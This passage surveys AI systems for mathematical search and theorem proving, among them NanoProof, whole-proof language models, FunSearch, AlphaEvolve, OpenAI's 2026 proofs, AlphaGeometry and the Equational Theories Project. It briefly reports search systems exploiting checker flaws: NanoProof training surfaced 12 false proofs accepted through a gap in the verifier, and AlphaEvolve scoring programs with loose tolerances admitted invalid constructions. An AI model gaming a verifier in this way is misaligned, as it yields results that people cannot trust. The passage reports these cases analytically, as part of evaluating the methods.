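AlphaProof's code and data are not public, and NanoProof is an attempt to rebuild this kind of system from open resources. Its model has about a billion weights and trained on its own proof attempts for 45 hours on four accelerators. Kripner and Straka tested it on miniF2F, a standard set of olympiad and undergraduate problems, and it proved 50.8% of the test problems with 16 attempts at each. They estimate that it used less than one ten-thousandth of the computation AlphaProof did.

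In one NanoProof run, 18% of the otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same branch, so NanoProof discarded them. At 32% of positions, the model proposed the same tactic more than once, which left fewer different tactics to try. Forcing more variety in the first word or symbol of each tactic raised the success rate by two percentage points in short searches.

Other step-by-step provers score much higher on miniF2F. Kripner and Straka list 73% for BFS-Prover, 76% for MPS-Prover and 86% for the larger version of BFS-Prover-V2, which reaches 95% when a general language model plans the proof. All of these start from large pretrained language models and treat a list of open goals as a single position. BFS-Prover uses best-first search without a trained value estimate, always extending the partial proof that the policy's probabilities rank highest. Its developers argue that this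 simpler search can beat AlphaZero's if the policy is strong enough. Hou also chose a simple search for a smaller Isabelle prover, because tree search was much slower. That prover keeps a fixed number of partial proofs and prefers those with the fewest remaining goals.

Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines a tree search over Lean proofs with reasoning in ordinary mathematical language. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that turned two research papers on problems of Paul Erdős into complete Lean proofs, including one of more than 14,000 lines. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

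Tactic search is also becoming a tool inside larger systems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes language-model agents that can hand individual goals to AlphaProof. The full system solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Since the agents also planned the proofs and wrote parts of them, these results don't measure tactic search on its own. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), an agent replaces the selection formula. It looks at the partial proofs and decides which strategy to try next, and a second agent carries it out.

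The strongest systems on miniF2F now write whole proofs, and one has reached 99.6%. Kripner and Straka still don't consider tactic search obsolete. They argue that a large language model can write proofs with little adaptation, whereas tactic search needs special training data and software that until recently existed only inside a few companies. It is still unknown whether a small model with a good search can match a large model for the same amount of computation. We can't tell from the scores above, because the systems differ in model size, number of attempts and version of Lean.

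### Soundness, completeness and failed searches

A guided search is only as sound as its verifier, which can have gaps. While training NanoProof, Kripner and Straka found 12 false proofs that the software connecting their program to Lean had accepted. That software ran each tactic but, at the time, didn't pass the result to Lean's kernel, the small core program that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean itself rejected the false proof printed in their paper. A search that learns from whatever gets accepted is good at finding such gaps, and each false proof could become training data. NanoProof now checks every step with the kernel during the search and checks the finished proof again separately.

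Completeness is easier to lose. To stay complete, a saturation prover must eventually select every waiting clause. ENIGMA's score ensures this as long as it penalizes length, because only finitely many clauses are short enough to be selected before any given one. The neural score in Vampire has no such safeguard, so a clause with a bad score could wait forever while better ones keep arriving. The loss is small in practice, since five strong strategies that Chvalovský and colleagues found for Vampire were already incomplete before they added a network.

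A tactic search usually leaves out more possible proofs, because it considers only the tactics the policy proposes. NanoProof starts with six sampled tactics at each position and limits each one to 24 tokens, so it can't find a proof that needs a longer tactic. But like AlphaProof, it samples new tactics at positions it visits often, which gives unlikely tactics another chance to be tried.

Search with learned guidance can still be reproducible. If its weights and random seed are fixed, a guided Vampire can repeat a run just as a deterministic system like Sergeev's can. Outsiders can't repeat AlphaProof's search because they don't have the model, but they can check its proofs, although the version of Lean matters. In the discussion that Wieser started, the mathematician Timothy Chow reported that one of the published proofs produced an error in a current version of Lean. A tactic used in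 the proof had changed, and Wieser pointed to the older version in which the proof was written.

We therefore learn little about a theorem when a tactic search fails to prove it. When AlphaProof failed on the two combinatorics problems, the reason could have been the policy, the value estimates, the time limit or the way people had stated the problems in Lean. A disproof shows that the statement is false, which is one reason to search for both a proof and a disproof. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, mathematicians who worked with DeepMind's agents found that even unsuccessful attempts deepened their understanding. Lean had already checked the finished parts of each attempt, so the mathematicians could concentrate on the goals that were still unproved.

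## What changes when a language model writes whole proofs or programs?

In whole-proof generation, a language model reads the theorem and writes a complete proof in Lean or Isabelle, which the proof assistant then accepts or rejects. A tactic search instead runs the proof assistant after every step. With whole proofs, the search space becomes the set of all texts the model could write. Attempts don't depend on one another, so thousands can run in parallel.

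A model that writes a whole proof at once gets feedback only after it finishes. An illegal step, which a tactic search would reject immediately, makes the whole attempt fail, so even a small error rate per line greatly reduces a long proof's chance of success.

A model that writes the whole proof can plan ahead. For example, it can start by proving a lemma that it will need 30 lines later. In one mode, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a small prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sketches the argument in ordinary language before writing the formal proof. The sketch goes inside a comment, which Lean ignores.

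### How far repeated sampling goes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a 1% chance of being a correct proof, 300 samples will include at least one correct proof about 95% of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, 300 samples succeed 0.00003% of the time and a million succeed 0.1% of the time. Reaching 95% would take three billion. Sampling can therefore make an unreliable model useful, but only if correct proofs aren't too rare. It also needs a verifier, because otherwise someone has to find the roughly three correct proofs among the 300 in the first case.

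Benchmarks report pass@k averaged over many problems, which hides how much the chance that one attempt succeeds varies from problem to problem. *ProofCompass* (Wischermann, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 51.6% of the problems in miniF2F with 128 attempts at each and 54.9% with 3,200. If the chance were the same for every problem, a rate of 51.6% at 128 attempts would imply almost 100% at 3,200. But making 25 times as many attempts added only about eight of the 244 problems. The prover finds some proofs quickly, and for most of the other problems its chance of success on each attempt is close to zero.

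Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimates that one attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Pro solves a minor open problem 0.4% of the time. If every problem had this chance, about 750 attempts at each would solve 95% of them. If instead the model can solve one problem in 250 and has no chance with the rest, more attempts won't help. Rybin thinks the truth is closer to the second case but wants more experiments.

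Independent attempts also waste partial progress. Naskręcki, in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, ran a model 11 times on a problem that needs seven separate ideas. Only one attempt gave the right answer, although together the attempts contained most of the solution. (One success in 11 is weak evidence about p, since it is compatible with anything from about 0.2% to 41%.)

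### Repairs and lemmas

The simplest way to keep partial progress is to repair a failed proof. The checker returns an error message with a line number, the software adds the failed proof and the message to the prompt, and the model writes a corrected version. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover with 32 billion weights that Lin and colleagues released in 2025, proved 88.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, and 90.4% with repairs. On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American undergraduate competition, it solved 86 problems with 184 attempts each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, about 20 times as large, had solved 47 with 1,024 attempts each.

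Repair works well for a wrong theorem name or a calculation that Lean can't complete by itself. It helps less when the whole approach is wrong, because the error message shows only where the formal proof failed.

Splitting a theorem into lemmas can save many more tries, because the program keeps each lemma it has proved. If there are five lemmas and the model proves each one in 10% of its tries, it needs about 50 tries in total instead of 100,000. This only works if the lemmas are true and together imply the theorem. A language model has seen many textbook proofs and can often propose plausible lemmas.

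In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2023), Jiang and colleagues had a model write an informal proof and turn it into a formal outline with gaps, which hammers then tried to fill. ProofCompass takes its lemmas from failed attempts instead. A large general model writes an informal proof, and a summary of it guides a smaller prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. If the first attempts fail, the software collects their intermediate claims and removes those with syntax errors. The large model selects the few that seem true and fit its informal proof. The smaller prover tries to prove each of these, then uses them to attempt the theorem.

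With this guidance, the small prover proved 55.3% of miniF2F with 128 attempts, about one problem more than it had proved alone with 3,200. The lemmas mainly reduced the computation needed for the search. The total saving is less than a factor of 25, though, because these counts cover only the small prover's attempts.

Newer provers combine these techniques. ByteDance's Seed-Prover revises its proofs using Lean's error messages, the lemmas it has already proved and its own summaries of earlier attempts. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Seed-Prover solves more than half of the problems in PutnamBench.

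### Finding the answer before the proof

When a competition problem asks for an answer, most benchmarks include that answer in the formal statement. Liu and colleagues removed it. In their system, a general open model, GPT-OSS-120B, solves the problem in ordinary language, checks its solution for errors and corrects them. It inserts its answer into the Lean statement, and Goedel-Prover-V2 tries to prove the completed statement.

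The system solved 36 PutnamBench problems, including 19 that required it to find the answer first. It also solved ten of the 100 combinatorics problems in CombiBench. Strong language models get more than 80% of the answers right on problems where the formal provers succeed less than 10% of the time. Writing the formal proof is therefore the main obstacle, though a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was right.

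The model's check of its own solution is not sound, so it can miss an error. The prover may then use its whole budget trying to prove a false statement.

Long-running agents use the same methods in a less fixed order. An agent may test small cases with a program, write an informal argument, ask another agent to look for a gap, and formalise a doubtful lemma. It can continue for hours, and earlier results influence what it tries next. Attempts within a run are therefore not independent, so the pass@k formula is of little use for describing what happens there.

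### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Developers train most whole-proof models with reinforcement learning. As with AlphaProof, training makes attempts that the checker accepts more probable, so the model learns little from a problem it never solves.

Yue and colleagues (2025) started a dispute about this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and often overtook them with hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the base models' existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

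Training can raise a model's success rate with one attempt but lower it with many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the rate to 80% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 2% to 40%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 300 attempts falls from 99.8% to 50%.

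Later papers disputed how general this result is. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that base models, given hundreds of attempts, often reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. When the team counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead.

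This second objection matters less for formal proofs, because Lean rejects a bad argument even if its answer happens to be right. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that a common training method mainly reinforces proofs that a Lean prover was already likely to produce. An extra reward for correct but unlikely proofs improved results when the prover was allowed many attempts. The loss of variety therefore comes at least partly from how developers train the models, and they can reduce it.

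The dispute is hard to settle because no finite number of failures shows that a model could never produce a solution. Even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1%. The distinction also matters little in practice. The base model could in principle produce a proof that has a probability of one in a billion, but nobody will find it by sampling. If training raises that probability to 1%, a few hundred attempts are usually enough.

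### FunSearch

A language model can also write a program that constructs a mathematical object. The verifier then scores the object, so a program that doesn't set a record can still help the search. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature*, uses this kind of feedback.

Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A point in dimension n is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points lie on a line if, at every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. In dimension 2, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points and therefore 2^6561 subsets, more than 10^1975.

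FunSearch doesn't ask the model for a list of points. People wrote a short program that sorts all the points by priority, then adds each one unless it would complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The search is a loop:

1. Run each program and score it by the size of its cap set, discarding programs that crash or take too long.
2. Pick two programs, favouring high scores, and put them in a prompt with the better one last.
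3. Have the model write the next version.
4. Test the new version, add it to the collection if it works, and repeat.

FunSearch keeps several separate collections of programs so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. It periodically empties the worst collections and restarts them with programs from the better ones.

After about 2.5 million samples, FunSearch found a function that produces a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

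The search was less remarkable than the 10^1975 possible subsets make it look. People had already excluded almost all of them before the model wrote anything, by choosing to search for short programs. A short program can describe only sets with a fairly regular structure, and many large cap sets have one. Even without a model, the same greedy program does far better than random guessing. If every point has the same priority and the program takes the points in numerical order, it keeps exactly those without a 2, which form a cap set of 256.

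FunSearch also did well against handwritten rules for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a program must fit them into as few bins as possible. In the largest test, with 100,000 items, a standard rule called best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. This comparison shows that the rule is good, but it doesn't isolate the language model's contribution, because best fit involves no search. That would require a comparison with a method that changes code at random, using the same scoring program and the same number of tests.

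### AlphaEvolve and simple sampling

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the loop to whole files of code instead of one short function. It uses stronger models and shows them more information about earlier results. Its developers say it often needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions. They tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. One of its programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

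Neither system proves that its constructions are the best possible. A cap set of 512 points shows that the maximum is at least 512, but ruling out a cap set of 513 points would take a different argument. The scoring program must also be written carefully, because the search favors high scores even when they result from a mistake in the program. In a later project with AlphaEvolve, Terence Tao and colleagues had to tighten scoring programs whose numerical tolerances allowed invalid constructions.

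Researchers disagree about how much the evolutionary loop contributes. Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several evolutionary methods on four problems with nine language models and found that sampling from a model without evolution was not enough. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni and colleagues (2026) tested plain repeated sampling and a simple method that shows the model some of its earlier programs. These matched or beat more elaborate systems on mathematical bounds and in two other areas.

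The two results may be compatible, since Gideoni and colleagues used newer models, which need less help to write a good program. They also found that how people set up the search space and what knowledge they put into the prompt mattered more than the details of the loop. This fits the cap-set result, which depended largely on the choice to search for a priority function.

### What OpenAI disclosed about three proofs

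In 2026 OpenAI used language models to settle three well-known open problems, with very different amounts of computation.

| | Unit distances (May) | Cycle double cover (July) | Navier–Stokes (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased general-purpose model | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Unreleased model, still in training |
| Agents | One output, "in one shot" | Up to 64 | About 10,000 in the successful group |
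| Time | Not given | Just under an hour | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean |
| Prompt | Not in the announcement | Published in full | Not in the announcement |
| Human direction during the run | None reported | None reported | Staff moved agents and shared results between groups |
| Failed attempts | Not given | Not given | Only total token use across all problems |

**Unit distances.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Grids give slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more. The model disproved the conjecture by finding point sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. Its proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ = 0.014 works.

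OpenAI (2026) stressed that nobody had trained the model specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search through proof strategies. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians, adds that the mathematical content came from a single run and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

"In one shot" describes only the successful run. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't report in its announcement how many there were or how many wrong proofs the model produced. In the *Remarks*, Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous results have come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that this result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Outside mathematicians checked this proof themselves, which was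 manageable because it is short.

Rybin estimated that the successful run cost less than $100. OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning is about 120 pages long. If the full text were 20 times as long, it would contain at most one or two million tokens. The highest raw price Rybin knew of was $50 per million tokens. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the unsuccessful runs.

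A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and a cycle is a closed loop of edges. The cycle double cover conjecture, from the 1970s, states that every graph has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice, unless removing a single edge would disconnect part of the graph. The proof in OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long.

A known result reduces the problem to graphs with three edges at every point. Another makes it possible to label each edge with a nonzero three-bit string so that the labels at each point add up to 000 (without carrying). The new step gives each edge a pair of strings that differ by its label. At a point with the labels 001, 010 and 011, for example, the pairs could be {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}, so every string appears on two of the edges or none. If this holds at every point, the edges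 that carry any given string form separate cycles, and each edge lies on exactly two cycles, one for each of its strings.

Such pairs are easy to find at a single point, but each edge must have the same pair at both ends. OpenAI's proof expresses this requirement as a system of linear equations and shows that the system always has a solution.

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* is mostly advice on how to manage a search and contains no hint of this idea. The main agent should start with varied approaches, keep a list of them and move agents away from crowded ones. It should mark an approach as blocked when the missing lemma is as hard as the conjecture. Other agents should try to refute every proposed proof by looking for specific mistakes, such as a closed path that repeats an edge.

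The prompt did give the model one important piece of mathematical guidance, which was to assume that the conjecture was true and had a proof. The model therefore did not have to look for a counterexample. In the unit distance problem, the same assumption would have misled it.

The prompt also demanded at least eight hours of work, but the run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's report on the proof. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the necessary effort. Nobody has published a comparison with a plain request, so it is unclear how much the instructions helped. Most of the instructions would suit any conjecture, and one mentions "this exact conjecture or benchmark", so OpenAI may have tried similar prompts on other problems.

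The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth external force, which the official problem allows. Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that the proof doesn't settle the question for a fluid with no external force.

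OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search that people redirected several times. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, staff started agents on all the open ones and some easier problems. They gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which the goal was either to prove smoothness or to find a singularity. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

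Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (internal friction). Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model during the run. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. Like FunSearch, this process fed good partial results back to the model, but people decided when to do so and which problem should get the computing power.

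The agents also built on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also relied heavily on it when they used AI models to prove a similar result for the Euler equations with an external force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on this approach for about a year, according to Scientific American.

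Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex for some of this work, which raised the question of whether their drafts had helped OpenAI's model. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. At first it could not completely rule out an influence through anonymised training data. Awan reports that OpenAI later ruled this out for Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months.

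The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, out of about 300 billion for all the problems, including Euler. OpenAI's account doesn't give a cost, but executives told reporters it was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. If Rybin's estimate for the unit distance proof is right, Navier–Stokes took at least 65,000 times as many tokens as that proof.

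### Successes without a denominator

A single agent is sometimes enough. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from another unreleased model. It said almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In August it had published ten proofs that each cost less than $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

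Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems were tried. A company that publishes ten proofs may have tried 12 problems or 1,000. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore fixed the list of problems in advance. They chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and gave each of five AI models $300 per problem and no human help. Only a proof or disproof in Lean counted. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

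The success rate is close to that of Google DeepMind's agents, which solved nine of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, though the two lists differ in difficulty. At $300, most attempts on hard open problems still fail. Neither figure measures what the same models could do with $10,000 or $1 million per problem.

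## How do the methods compare on the same problems?

A fixed list of problems also lets researchers compare different kinds of search. Such comparisons are possible in Olympiad geometry, a large collection of algebraic laws, and chess, but the conditions were never equal. The programs ran on different hardware, examined very different numbers of candidates, and sometimes differed in what their rules could express.

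### Thirty geometry problems

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that divides the work between a deduction engine and a language model. The engine starts from the given facts and applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" until nothing new follows. It also writes equalities between angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and solves them together. A fixed set of points allows only finitely many facts of these kinds, so the engine can derive every one that follows, usually in seconds or minutes.

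Many olympiad proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. In a simple example, the goal is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine fails with the three given points, so the language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then finds that triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, and therefore equal angles. AlphaGeometry uses the language model only to propose such points. This step has an infinite branching factor, as guessing a lemma does, because there is no limit to the points one could add.

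The model learned from synthetic problems instead of human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it needed. When a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed extra points.

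AlphaGeometry keeps the 512 most promising sets of added points, samples 32 continuations of each, and runs the engine on every result, for up to 16 rounds. These settings allow almost 250,000 engine runs per problem.

The test set consists of 30 problems from International Mathematical Olympiads since 2000. The table combines results from several papers.

| Method | Where the extra points come from | Solved (of 30) |
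|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No extra points | 14 |
| Wu's method | No extra points | 10 or 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules | Templates written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | A trained language model | 25 reported, 24 after a correction |
| Random points with a faster engine | Chance | 25 |
| HAGeo | Heuristics applied to an accurate diagram | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several newer language models | 30 |

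Wu's method, named after Wu Wen-tsün, replaces the search with algebra. It gives every point coordinates and turns the assumptions and the goal into polynomial equations. Suppose a triangle has a right angle at C = (0, 0), with A = (a, 0) and B = (0, b), and the goal is to show that the midpoint M = (m, n) of AB is as far from C as from A. Since M is the midpoint, one of the assumptions is 2m − a = 0. The goal, m² + n² = (m − a)² + n², simplifies to a(2m − a) = 0. Its left side is a multiple of 2m − a, which is zero by assumption, so the theorem holds.

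In general, the method divides the goal by the assumptions one after another and checks whether the remainder is zero. Like Wang's program for propositional logic, it requires no guessing, but the polynomials can become enormous.

In principle, Wu's method can decide all 30 problems. Trinh and colleagues gave it a score of ten, the number that an existing implementation decided within 48 hours, while a later run by Sinha and colleagues solved 15. Both scores therefore depend on the implementation and the limits on time and memory. Wu's method solves some problems that AlphaGeometry misses, and together they solve 27.

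### Random points and a faster engine

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with a random choice of points and solved 25 problems. They also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's proof for the first problem of the 2020 olympiad. One step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. Without that problem, AlphaGeometry's score falls to 24, one fewer than the random method's.

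This comparison doesn't show that the language model contributed nothing, because the two programs used different engines. On the same machine, Duan and colleagues' engine took 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's. Their engine can also handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's can't.

Giving one point two names can simplify a proof. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to define X′ as a point where line a meets the circle, and then prove that X′ also lies on b. X and X′ must then be the same point, so X lies on the circle.

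The fairest test of the language model uses AlphaGeometry's own engine, which solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the model. With hand-written rules instead of the model, the engine solved only 18, although 250 processors tried different constructions for an hour and a half. The model was also useful with much less search, as AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when it kept only eight sets of points per round instead of 512.

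The hand-written rules in that test were fixed templates. Under one of them, if OA and OB are perpendicular and equally long, the program extends AO beyond O by the same length. Duan and colleagues wrote more flexible heuristics for their own system, HAGeo. It calculates an accurate diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point, or a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. Two lines are enough to define a point, so a third line through it suggests a fact that may be worth proving. HAGeo picks randomly among such points, adds them in up to six rounds, and runs the engine again.

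HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems with 4,096 attempts at each. It needed no graphics processor and far fewer attempts than the maximum in AlphaGeometry's settings, but its engine was faster than AlphaGeometry's, and people supplied the knowledge behind its heuristics.

The test set is also too small and too easy to rank these methods precisely. The engines alone solve about half of the 30 problems, so only the other 15 or 16 test the methods for choosing points. Users of a Chinese olympiad platform rated the difficulty of such problems from 1 to 7, and these 30 average 2.85. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 problems with an average difficulty of 3.47.

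| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | Random, 8,192 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

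The columns for random points and HAGeo give the cleanest comparison because both methods use the same engine. Making four times as many random attempts solved 14 more problems, while using HAGeo's heuristics to choose better points, with the number of attempts unchanged, solved 59 more. On problems above difficulty 4, the heuristics raised the number solved from 15 to 35.

The AlphaGeometry column is less informative because Duan and colleagues reduced AlphaGeometry's search to 16 sets of points and eight rounds to fit the same 64-core machine and time limits, and the system still used its own slow engine. Running AlphaGeometry's language model with HAGeo's engine would separate the effect of the model from that of the engine, but neither paper reports that experiment.

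### AlphaGeometry2

Google DeepMind improved both parts of its system. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewritten engine that averages 3.4 seconds on 25 hard problems, down from about 1,180. The team also trained several Gemini-based models on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Several searches run in parallel and share any facts they prove about the original problem. AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems, or 28 when it ran in the first system's setup.

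It also solved 42 of the 50 problems translated from all the olympiad geometry questions set between 2000 and 2024. The engine alone solved 16 of them.

Even these stronger models depended heavily on search. One model solved two of 26 problems that need extra points when it always gave its most probable answer, and nine when it was sampled 32 times per problem without a search tree. The rest required adding points over several rounds, with the engine checking what it could prove after each addition.

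### Twenty-two million implications

The second comparison involves far more questions, most of them much easier. Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to find out which algebraic laws imply which others. The laws concern an operation, written ◇, that combines two elements of a set into one. One example is the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. Nothing else is assumed about the operation.

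Participants in the Equational Theories Project asked, for every ordered pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, whether the first implies the second. By April 2025 they had answered all 22,028,942 questions with proofs in Lean (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025, *The Equational Theories Project*).

If one law implies another, there is always a proof that uses the first law to rewrite one side of the second into the other. Otherwise, there is a counterexample, an operation that satisfies the first law but not the second. For instance, x ◇ x = x does not imply the commutative law, because the operation x ◇ y = x satisfies the first law but is not commutative.

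About 8.2 million of the implications are true. A brute-force search that applied laws directly to other laws proved around 15,000 of them. Chaining those results (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) gave about four million more, roughly half of the total. Automated provers such as Vampire and Prover9 could handle the rest, and people proved very few by hand. Only 10,657 true implications needed their own proof.

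These proofs are easy for modern provers. With its default settings, Prover9 can derive all the consequences of a law on the list within a second, except for two laws and their mirror images.

Refuting the roughly 13.9 million false implications took more varied methods. An operation on a small set can be written as a table, and there are about 4.3 billion such tables for sets of two to four elements. A program tested all of them in 165 CPU-hours and refuted 13,632,566 implications. Bolan and colleagues report this as 96.3% of the false ones, but their counts give 98.4%. Just 524 of the tables were enough for all these refutations.

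Plain enumeration was therefore extremely effective, but it could not be extended to tables with five elements. There are about 3 × 10^17 of these, and testing them all at the same rate would take more than a million CPU-years. Random sampling helped little, because a random table satisfies few interesting laws.

Restricting the search to operations with some structure worked much better. One fruitful family consists of operations of the form x ◇ y = ax + by, calculated modulo a prime number. Take the law

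x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y)

and the operation x ◇ y = x + 7y modulo 11. The inner brackets work out at 8x + 3y, and the whole right-hand side at 56x + 22y, which equals x modulo 11. The law therefore holds, but x ◇ x = 8x, so the law x ◇ x = x fails. There are about 10^126 tables with 11 elements, but only 121 choices of a and b modulo 11. The restriction excludes nearly everything, yet useful examples are far more common among what remains.

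People had to devise special constructions to refute perhaps two dozen false implications. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines. Some of the implications had no finite counterexample, so no search through tables could have refuted them. Participants also asked which implications hold if only finite sets count. They settled all of those except one and its mirror image, which were still open when they published their report in December 2025.

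Participants applied all the methods to the same statements, and Lean checked every answer, so the scores measure the same thing. Other conditions varied. Participants tried less demanding methods first and used different machines, and many were still learning to use the provers. The methods also overlap, so one method's count includes many statements that another could have settled.

### The same program with better information

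One search from the project shows how much a few extra facts can help a program without changing its algorithm. Participants used Mace4, which fills in tables and backtracks when a law fails, to look for a finite counterexample to an implication. With the original formulas, it had not finished ruling out tables with 11 elements after seven hours.

The participants then worked out by hand that one of the maps in the problem never sends two elements to the same place. Adding this fact reduced the search to less than five minutes, and adding another known consequence of the law reduced it to under a second. The smallest counterexample has 15 elements, a size the original search could hardly have reached. Before learning to run the search this way, they had built a counterexample with 232 elements from theory.

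Adding a stronger version of the first fact slowed Mace4 down, even though the stronger version was true and ruled out no solutions. Every extra formula takes time to check, so it speeds up the search only if it removes enough candidates to save more time than the checks take.

### What language models contributed

Language models played a small part in the project. They helped write user interfaces and complete Lean code, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. Bolan and colleagues found that, on most of the difficult cases, the models produced no useful ideas that people hadn't already proposed. The project used the public models of late 2024 and early 2025, so this finding doesn't show what current models can do.

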